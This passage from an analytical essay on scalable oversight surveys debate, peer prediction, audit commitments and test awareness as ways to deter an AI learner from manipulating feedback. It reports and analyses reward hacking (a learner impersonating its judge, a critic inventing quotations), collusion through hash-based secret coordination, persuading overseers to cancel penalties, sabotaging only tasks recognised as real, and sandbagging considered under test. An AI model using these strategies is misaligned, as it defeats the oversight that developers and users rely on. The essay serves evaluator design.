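Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Deterrence needs this kind of improvement, which raises detection without adding false alarms. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an evaluator can test in advance whether a critic will be useful, at least on tasks where the evaluator knows the answers.

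Debate may also be the wrong format for very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This format did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judges, but 3 to 4% worse with the stronger ones.

### Training a learner against a critic

A learner in training can discover weaknesses in the judge that it would never have found in a single debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came close to testing deterrence directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never learned from its mistakes, and training never used the correct answers. In one version, the learner worked alone. In another, a critic argued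 that the learner's solution was wrong, and the judge read both the solution and the critique before voting. The learner's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the learner's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding text that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. With a critic, these tricks didn't develop, and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers as at the start. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a learner rewarded according to the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak with a critic, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

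This is good evidence that a critic can stop a learner from gaining by manipulation, even when the learner is actively searching for ways to manipulate. But the critic also learned to manipulate. In early experiments with no limit on length, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them.

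Even when the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them, because it received more reward when the learner lost. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it voted, the critic routinely invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the learner reply offset much of the damage.

The learner in these experiments was not superhuman. It started slightly below the judge's level in mathematics, although it soon overtook the judge, and the two models had similar training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between people and a superhuman system could produce different failures. Errors are also easier to demonstrate in mathematics than in, say, a research plan.

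### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about others

Peer prediction doesn't ask anyone to judge whether an answer is right. It grew out of economists' work on how to get honest reviews when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. A further model, which they call the expert although it may be far weaker than the participants, predicts what one participant answered. It does this twice, without and then with another participant's answer in view. If $A_s$ is the answer it sees and $A_t$ the answer it predicts, the participant that wrote $A_s$ scores

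$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

The score is positive if the answer improved the expert's prediction and negative if the answer made it worse. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then averages the results. It can also use a scoring rule to reward the experts for accurate probabilities.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and each participant independently has an 80% chance of believing the right answer. Two honest participants then agree 68% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. The expert has these probabilities but no other information about the bridge. Before seeing the learner's answer, it assigns a 50% chance to the second participant having said "yes". After seeing the learner answer "yes", it raises that to 68%. If the second participant did say "yes",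 the learner scores $\ln(0.68/0.5)$, or about 0.31. If not, it scores $\ln(0.32/0.5)$, or about −0.45.

| Learner's strategy | How often it agrees with an honest peer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Say what it believes | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always say "yes", or toss a coin | 50% | −0.07 |
| Say the opposite of what it believes | 32% | −0.21 |

The learner loses about 0.27 per answer by lying rather than being honest. If it gained 0.5 from elsewhere by lying, the developer could outweigh that gain by doubling the scores. This works even if the expert has no opinion about the bridge.

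### When honesty is an equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for all the participants and experts to be honest, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average score. An honest participant's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the others' answers, which measures how much its answer reveals about theirs. Distorting its answer can reduce this information but can't increase it.

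The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. Their second theorem allows different priors if they come independently from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, because a lie that appeals to one expert's peculiar beliefs will fail with the others. The number required can be large. If we set both of the theorem's limits on disagreement to 1, allow a gain from lying of up to 0.1, and want 95% confidence on a yes-or-no question, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and as many experts. This number is sufficient, but fewer may be enough in practice.

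The proof also assumes that a participant knows nothing beyond its answer. A superhuman learner will usually know more, including where its peers go wrong. Suppose the learner always knows the truth about bridges, its peers are right 80% of the time overall, and the expert knows both facts. The learner is then asked whether an unusual design is safe. It knows the design is unsafe, but 80% of its peers will call it safe. Its average score is −0.64 if it truthfully says "no" and 0.19 if it says "yes". In this case, peer prediction would train the best-informed system to repeat its peers' mistake. Longer answers might solve the problem, because an explanation of why the design is deceptive could help the expert foresee the peers' error.

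### Tests with weak experts and strong deceivers

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones then restored most of the lost accuracy. Peer prediction worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though its expert had only 135 million parameters.

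They also tested how well the scores distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can predict less of an answer on its own and relies more on what it is shown, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, wasn't among the deceivers but took part in a separate test, which found that better models generally earn higher scores.

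Results varied widely around these averages. In one set of comparisons, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, higher scores went with slightly less accurate answers overall. An evaluator would therefore have to use questions with known answers to choose its expert and subjects.

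None of the deceivers had trained against the score. Most were prompted to deceive. Others had trained on deceptive answers, and one was the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained on a different reward. When Qiu and colleagues did train a model on peer-prediction scores, they used a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which scored well. The learner in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could do this, and it began impersonating the judge. The results on size are therefore evidence that peer prediction can expose deceivers that haven't trained against it, but they don't establish how it would fare against a superhuman learner that had.

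In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested a related method against deliberate attacks. Their method has a model judge whether two responses seem to describe the same source, such as the same document or paper, rather than which response is better. They altered the responses in four ways designed to distort the scores while keeping the meaning. Given one faithful and one unfaithful pair of responses, their method ranked the faithful pair higher 70 to 77% of the time, compared with 54 to 67% for ordinary AI judges. This is reassuring, although people devised the attacks in advance, and a learner in training might find better ones.

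### Agreement without truth

An equilibrium protects only against a participant that changes strategy alone. If everyone in the bridge example reversed their answers and the expert learned to expect this, they would all earn the same 0.07 as before. This is also an equilibrium, so the scores give participants no reason to prefer the honest one. Training from an honest starting point might keep them in the honest equilibrium.

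Participants that coordinate can do much better than a tie. Suppose several copies of a learner ignore the bridge, hash the question's wording with SHA-256, and answer "yes" if the last bit is 1. A weak expert can't compute the hash, but it learns from earlier questions that these copies always agree. Seeing one copy's answer therefore raises its confidence in predicting another's from 50% to nearly 100%, which earns a score of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, about ten times the score for honesty. If the expert has learned how each pair behaves, using this rule scores higher than honesty once more than about 9% of the other participants use it.

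The guarantees exclude this kind of coordination. Robertson and Koyejo state that theirs applies to agents that only process their own information and share no source of randomness. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. A smaller expert handled deceivers better. Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future work.

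Debaters could collude too. The developer gives the winner whatever reward it takes from the loser, so the penalty for losing doesn't change the pair's total. Suppose two copies of a system care about their joint total, and each manipulation that escapes notice brings them an extra 0.5. If the critic keeps quiet about a manipulation, the pair gains 0.5, however large the penalty for losing. To deter them, the developer needs a penalty that falls on both, such as one imposed through the random reviews that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for evaluators. Keeping the copies apart may not prevent collusion, since agents found a way to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face.

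Systems can also fail together unintentionally. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well juries of small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. If three judges as good as that single model had made independent mistakes, a majority would have been right about 97% of the time. The best judges made mostly the same mistakes, so adding more of them hardly helped.

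Training can then enlarge the shared weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems to satisfy a judge that was a copy of the same model. The share of answers that the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The gap between the judge's detection and false-alarm rates fell from 31 percentage points to 6. With a gain of 0.5, the penalty spread needed for deterrence would have risen from 1.6 to about 8.5. The effect extended beyond the judge used in training, so an evaluator that consulted a related model for a second opinion might also be fooled. The problem was milder with a Llama model that was a stricter judge to begin with.

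People share biases too, which AISI warns are highly correlated across judges and over time. Adding jurors therefore offers little protection against a learner that has found a common bias. Peer prediction and debate also reward sincerity more directly than accuracy. In peer prediction, participants who all sincerely believe a falsehood will support each other's scores, and in a debate, a mistaken judge may penalise the only debater that is right.

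### What the tools still require

Debate reduces the evaluator's need to know the learner's options more than the other tools do. The critic has to find a flaw in the work itself, so nobody needs to list the possible flaws beforehand. However, the developer still needs to know how the debaters might exploit the judge, and Kenton and colleagues discovered the bias towards long critiques only by observing it. Peer prediction doesn't require a list of possible lies either, provided that each participant acts alone, but the developer would also have to foresee secret codes.

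Debate and peer prediction both let the evaluator be much weaker than the learner, but they require another capable participant. In most forms of debate, this is the critic, and in prover–estimator debate it is an estimator with more computing power than the learner. Li and colleagues' critic can rely on random sampling instead, but only for stable claims. In peer prediction, the expert can be tiny, but the peers need enough knowledge of the question to give informative answers. If the learner is the most capable system in existence, the only systems that match it may be its copies or close relatives, which are also the most likely to collude with it or share its mistakes.

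Neither tool can create missing evidence. Suppose the learner installed CUDA, deleted the error messages and is now asked whether the installation worked. If no other system has seen the computer, the peers' answers contain no information about what happened there, and an expert that knows this gives the learner a score of zero whether it lies or not. A critic could only guess, unless it had access to the computer and could run the program itself.

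## Can commitments deter a learner that outthinks the evaluator?

A superhuman learner can predict and exploit the decisions of a weaker evaluator that chooses its responses case by case. The evaluator can sometimes avoid this by committing in advance to a policy it can't change, so that the learner can only look for its best response to that policy. In the inspection game, for example, a binding audit rate of 26% makes honesty the better choice however capable the learner is.

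When an evaluator commits to an audit policy and the learner responds to it, economists call the interaction a Stackelberg game. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to its possible actions, can do at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. An evaluator can therefore announce that it will audit 26% of outputs without revealing which ones, so the learner doesn't find out where it could cheat undetected. The result assumes that the payoffs are known, so an evaluator that misjudges how much the learner gains from manipulation can commit itself to a bad policy.

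### Choosing the audit rates

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study a firm that scores applicants and commits to auditing some of their claims. An applicant below the pass mark can improve honestly, fake something or give up. In their running example, passing is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so each percentage point added to the chance of detection lowers the expected payoff from faking by 0.02.

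| Way to pass | Cost without audits | Cost with 5% detection | Cost with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes assets at 5% and earns the credential at 40%, but less auditing would be enough. Faking assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so a detection probability just above 20% deters it, and one just above 15% deters faking income. This saving corresponds to the gain $g$ in the inspection game, so $g$ depends on how hard honest work is. If every honest way to pass cost more than 1, audits could still stop the faking, but the applicant would give up instead of improving. A learner might likewise abstain from tasks where no honest work would satisfy the evaluator.

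Keeping the audit rate secret doesn't help in this model. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that applicants who can't see the rate believe it is at most the true one. If they believe the firm detects 10% of fake asset claims when it detects 20%, faking seems to cost only 0.4, so they do it. Secrecy would help if applicants overestimated the rate, but a learner that is good at estimating is unlikely to make that mistake for long. Secrecy also lets the evaluator audit less without being noticed, which brings back the inspection game without commitment, where manipulation persists.

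The learner can often see only part of the evaluator's policy. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies defenders whose opponents observe only some aspects of what they do. For example, a learner might know how often the evaluator audits but not how carefully. The evaluator can then commit to a frequency, but it still has a reason to save money by auditing less carefully, and the learner will expect it to.

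A cautious evaluator can choose a policy that would work even if the learner knew it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for AI oversight because real audit policies tend to leak. It cites Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard, which have used Stackelberg models to plan patrols. This use is encouraging evidence about human attackers, and the attackers in the paper's proposals are also mostly people, such as annotators who corrupt training data.

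An evaluator that can commit to a policy still has to work out which policy to choose. Suppose each task offers the learner two ways to cheat, different tasks offer different pairs, and the evaluator can watch only some of the methods. Watching one method in a pair achieves nothing if the learner can use the other. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best selection under a fixed inspection budget is NP-hard, so no known procedure solves every large case efficiently. An efficient procedure does exist if the evaluator instead pays for each inspection and has no cap.

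An evaluator that doesn't know how much the learner gains from cheating could try different audit rates and keep the ones that work. Under Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's general guarantee, halving the average loss from not knowing the best rates takes about 8 times as many rounds with one method of cheating and about 4,000 times as many with ten. A better procedure might be faster. But they also note that participants who stay for many rounds could cheat less at first to mislead the auditor. A learner with foresight could do this to get a lower audit rate.

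An evaluator that audits at random under a binding rule therefore doesn't need to reason as well as the learner, at least once the game has begun. It must still know the learner's methods, and manipulation must still leave a trace. The evaluator also has to keep auditing honest work for as long as it wants the learner to stay honest.

### Giving manipulable feedback less weight

An evaluator can also reduce manipulation without detecting it. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decisions based on data that people can distort. People distort the data more when a decision depends more heavily on them, which makes the data less informative. Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision maker should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than would seem best once they arrive.

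The arithmetic of inflated ratings, from the discussion of signal jamming, shows why. The learner produces work of quality $q$ and inflates its rating by $bk$, where $b$ is the weight the evaluator puts on ratings and $k$ measures how easily the learner inflates them. Suppose $k$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, independently of quality, and quality also has a variance of 1. After subtracting the average inflation, the evaluator uses the weighted rating as its estimate of quality, which is also the reward. Its average squared error is

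$$(1-b)^2 + b^4.$$

The first term grows when the evaluator ignores real differences in quality, and the second grows when it mistakes differences in inflation for differences in quality.

| Weight on ratings | How the evaluator chooses it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores ratings | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Chooses after seeing ratings, as the learner expects | 0.32 |
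| 1 | Takes differences at face value | 1.00 |

The commitment reduces the error by about 9% compared with the uncommitted equilibrium, but the evaluator has an incentive to break it. Once the learner has limited its inflation in response to a weight of 0.59, the ratings are more reliable, and the evaluator could reduce its error to 0.26 by switching to a weight of 0.74. A learner that expected the switch would inflate more, and the weight would return to its uncommitted equilibrium value of 0.68. The working-paper version, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), describes the committed rule as "flatter" and as wasting some information after the fact.

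This approach requires the evaluator to know roughly how much inflation varies, but not how the learner inflates its ratings, and it doesn't depend on audits detecting anything. If the standard deviation of $k$ tripled to 3, the best committed weight would fall to one third and the error would rise to 0.56. More capable learners might therefore force the evaluator to rely on feedback less and less.

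A weight of 0.59 also reduces the reward for good work, since an improvement worth 1 raises the learner's reward by only 0.59. The developer can't solve this by multiplying all rewards, because that would also increase the gain from inflation. Audits can sometimes make up for what is lost by lowering the weight. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse an extreme case in which everybody can easily fake the highest possible score. No pass mark then separates good applicants from bad ones, so the score is useless on its own, but perfect, free audits would restore its full value. A rating out of ten also has a highest score, so the evaluator can't always counter inflation by demanding higher ratings.

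### Re-examining stored work with better tools

A developer could store a learner's outputs and commit to auditing them again in a few years, when the evaluator may have better tools. The learner can't improve the disguise of an output it has already submitted, so the gap that matters is the one between the old learner and the new evaluator.

Under the Elo formula, an evaluator 636 points behind the learner needs a penalty spread of 20 to deter a manipulation worth 0.5. If better tools raise the evaluator's rating by 445 points before it re-examines the work, the gap shrinks to 191 points and a spread of 2 is enough, as long as the learner cares as much about a later penalty as an immediate one. The evaluator must eventually be able to reason as well as the learner and see a trace, and the learner must expect this, but the evaluator needs neither ability today.

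The developer has to store more than the final output. If the learner might delete the error messages from a failed CUDA installation, the developer needs a copy where the learner can't reach it. Such records take up space and may contain users' private data. Some evidence will be unreadable even if it is stored. Nobody will be able to recover the input from the string that the learner made with SHA-256 unless somebody learns to reverse the function.

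A developer that promises to audit for manipulation may not follow through, because by then the manipulation has already happened and another audit costs money. It has more reason to do the audit if it can use the findings to train its next model. Even if the developer keeps its promise, a delayed penalty will not deter a learner that cares only about the reward for its current output. It could deter one that cares about staying in use or about how its successors behave.

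### Paying the learner to disclose manipulation

A learner that finds a new way to manipulate feedback normally gains by keeping it secret. The evaluator could change this by committing to reward disclosure, but the effect depends on what exactly it rewards.

An amnesty that rewards the learner for admitting it manipulated a particular output can uncover past manipulation, but it can't make future honesty worthwhile if deterrence has already failed. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 and undetectable manipulation earns 1.5. The learner will confess only if it ends up with at least 1.5. But then manipulating and confessing earns more than honest work, so the learner has a reason to do it every time. If confessing leaves it with less than 1, honest work earns more than confessing, but manipulating silently still earns the most.

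Rewarding the learner once for each new method it discloses is more promising, because the evaluator can close the loophole after the first report. If a method would earn the learner an extra 0.5 on each of 1,000 outputs before anyone noticed, the learner would disclose it for a reward above 500. The evaluator may be able to check the disclosure easily even if it could not have found the method itself. For example, the learner that faked its coin tosses could show the input it gave to SHA-256, and the evaluator could then supply the tosses itself.

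Such payments relax the assumption that the evaluator knows everything the learner can do. But the evaluator also doesn't know how much an undisclosed method is worth to the learner. If it offers 100, the learner will report the methods worth less than that and keep the better ones. A reward large enough to make the learner disclose its best methods also trains it to look for more, and perhaps to create faults that it can report later. The developer can limit this by paying only for weaknesses in its own checks, not for faults in the learner's work. It must also pay after it has learned the method, even though it would lose nothing on that occasion by refusing.

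A developer can also reward honest work. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite research by Andrew Estornell and colleagues, who found that it can be worth spending part of an audit budget on subsidising honest improvement. In the applicant example, a subsidy of 0.1 for the credential reduces what an applicant saves by faking assets from 0.4 to 0.3, so the detection probability needed to deter faking falls from 20% to 15%.

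### When the learner sees the commitment imperfectly

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight doubt about what the first player did can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) uses payoffs for Bagwell's example that also fit a choice between strict and lax auditing. The evaluator's payoff comes first in each cell.

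| | Learner is honest | Learner manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator is strict | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Evaluator is lax | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the learner can see the evaluator's choice, the evaluator chooses to be strict, the learner is honest, and the evaluator gets a payoff of 5. If the two choose at the same time, being lax is better for the evaluator whatever the learner does, so the learner manipulates and the evaluator gets 4.

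Now suppose the learner gets a report of the evaluator's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the learner is certain that the evaluator is strict, it will treat any report of laxity as a mistake and stay honest. But then the evaluator can secretly be lax and get 6. The learner can foresee this, so it can't be certain that the evaluator is strict. The only equilibrium without random choices is the one in which the evaluator is lax and the learner manipulates, and this is true even if only one report in a million is wrong.

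Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. With a 99% accurate report, there is also an equilibrium in which the evaluator is strict 99% of the time. The learner is honest whenever the report is "strict" and about half the time when it is "lax". The honesty the evaluator would lose by being lax just offsets what it would gain.

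| Accuracy of the report | How often the evaluator is strict | Evaluator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 4.5 |
| 60% | never | 4 |

Most of the advantage therefore survives as long as the report is reasonably accurate. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for games with more players, except in special cases where payoffs happen to coincide. A more capable learner should also be better at finding out what the evaluator has done, which would reduce this particular problem.

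Bagwell's bad equilibrium still exists alongside the good one, so it matters which one players reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested this with students in Berlin. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose the committed action rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Without noise, it was 14 in the last round, apparently because some students got bored and tried something else. These results favour van Damme and Hurkens. But *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) found that almost all of a wide range of evolutionary and learning processes allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. This is a concern for learners that training shapes without foresight, because they resemble these processes more than they resemble the students.

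The noise is harmful only because the evaluator can secretly choose to be lax. If an outside body runs the random draws and pays for the audits, the evaluator no longer has that choice. The learner still has to know about the arrangement but doesn't have to keep checking the evaluator's behaviour.

A learner can also infer the policy from experience if it finds out which outputs the evaluator has audited. Because its estimate will be imprecise, deterrence works better when the audit rate is well above the critical rate. If the critical rate is 25% and the true rate is 26%, a learner that estimates the rate from 1,000 outputs will get a figure below 25% more than a fifth of the time. With a true rate of 30%, this almost never happens. The extra audits reduce the evaluator's payoff much less than manipulation would. In the earlier example from Das and colleagues, the agency's worst-case payoff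 is 0.25 if it audits exactly a quarter of the high claims and nearly 1.875 if it audits slightly more.

### Threats that somebody has to carry out

Schelling's other condition is that the commitment can't be reversed. The developer loses nothing by deducting 2 from a reward during training, so a learner has little reason to doubt that it will happen. But suppose the developer would lose 100 by withdrawing a valuable model and 10 by leaving it in use after catching it manipulating feedback. A learner that can work this out will expect to stay in use, so it will ignore the threat. A human employee might be unsure what the boss would do, but a learner that outthinks the evaluator may predict the developer's decision better than the evaluator can.

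The developer might still carry out the threat to protect its reputation. Withdrawing one model would be worthwhile if it prevented losses of 10 from each of 20 later ones. But it would deter later models only if they learned what happened and saw their own situation as similar. Smaller penalties that follow automatically are easier to believe.

More elaborate threats may not be necessary. An agency could, for example, threaten to audit everybody if the overall pattern of claims looked wrong. Das and colleagues use such threats in their proofs, but find that they work no better for the agency than well-chosen fixed audit rates, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. An evaluator can therefore use a simple rule without losing much.

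A superhuman learner could also work on the person who has to carry out the penalty. After an audit finds manipulation, it might argue that the finding is a false alarm or that the rule was never meant for such a case. If it escapes a fraction $t$ of penalties in this way, deterrence requires

$$a\,d\,(1-t)\,S \ge g.$$

With an audit rate of 26%, perfect detection, a spread of 2 and a gain of 0.5, manipulation becomes worthwhile if the learner can avoid about 4% of penalties through persuasion. At an audit rate of 50%, it would have to avoid half of them. Current models already out-persuade expert debaters in text, so a 4% margin looks far too small.

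The evaluator can apply penalties automatically and give the learner no way to contact anyone who could cancel them. But then penalties for false alarms can't be cancelled either, which hurts honest learners and can distort training. The code that applies the penalties also becomes a target, like the parameter tiles in Everitt and colleagues' grid. A binding rule keeps the evaluator from changing its mind, but the learner must also be unable to reach whatever enforces the rule.

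### Recognising an audit

Everything so far assumes that the learner can't tell when it faces an audit. Suppose the evaluator audits 10% of tasks, and some cue in the task tells the learner whether to expect an audit. The cue is right 90% of the time, for audited and unaudited tasks alike. Among 1,000 tasks, 10 audited ones and 810 unaudited ones will look safe. The chance of an audit on a task that looks safe is therefore

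$$\frac{10}{10+810} \approx 1.2\%.$$

Without the cue, a spread of 5 would be enough to deter a manipulation worth 0.5. With the cue, the evaluator would need a spread of 41 to deter manipulation on tasks that look safe to manipulate. If it sets the spread at 6, the learner manipulates 82% of its outputs. But audits find manipulation only when the cue is wrong, which happens in one audit out of ten, so the evaluator may conclude that the learner manipulates only 10% of its outputs. If more realistic audits made the cue right only 60% of the time, the spread needed would fall from 41 to about 7.3.

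If the evaluator chooses which outputs to audit after the learner has submitted them, the tasks can't reveal which ones will be audited. Hiding this is harder when the evaluator needs to test a model before anyone uses it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) analyses that situation as a game. A company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 test tasks, then uses it for 10,000 real ones unless it catches the assistant writing insecure code. An assistant trying to plant security flaws has to decide when to do so.

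If the company assumed that such an assistant would sabotage a random 1% of tasks whatever the circumstances, a clean test record would lower a 50% chance that the assistant was a saboteur to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant plans around the tests. The table shows what it would do if it gained only from planting flaws in real tasks. The middle row applies Kovařík and colleagues' model to a case where 1% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test.

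| What the assistant can recognise | Its best plan | Chance of passing the tests | Flaws planted if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sabotage about 1 task in 1,000 | 37% | about 10 |
| 1% of real tasks | Sabotage only those | 100% | about 100 |
| Every real task | Sabotage all of them | 100% | 10,000 |

Doubling the number of tests would halve the flaws in the first row but make no difference in the other two. With 1,000 tests, the assistant does better to wait for an unmistakable sign that a task is real once more than about 1 real task in 1,000 contains such a sign. It can be bad at recognising tests in general, as long as it is occasionally sure that it isn't in one.

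Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can "pretend", meaning it does whatever best serves its own aims without any risk of detection. A saboteur with this option would never simply comply, and more realistic tests wouldn't change that, because the company can't tell pretending from good work.

Recognising tests doesn't require foresight. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to select against fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during those episodes. Training could similarly produce a learner that manipulates feedback except during audits, even if it has no concept of an audit.

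Language models now sometimes say that they are being tested. In an example cited by Kovařík and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers in a biology test because the instructions suggested that a high score would prevent its release. It then decided that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Its correct answers are therefore weak evidence of how it would have behaved if it had thought nobody was checking. Models in early 2025 were still unimpressive on benchmarks of test awareness, but Kovařík and colleagues expected them to improve. It is hard to tell how much they have improved, because a model that mentions tests less often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may still recognise them.

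Better AI will also help developers write realistic tests. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether tests will become more realistic as fast as models get better at recognising them, and they consider the evidence that testing must eventually fail far from conclusive. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by auditing real work after the fact, but only where the harm from a first manipulation would be tolerable.
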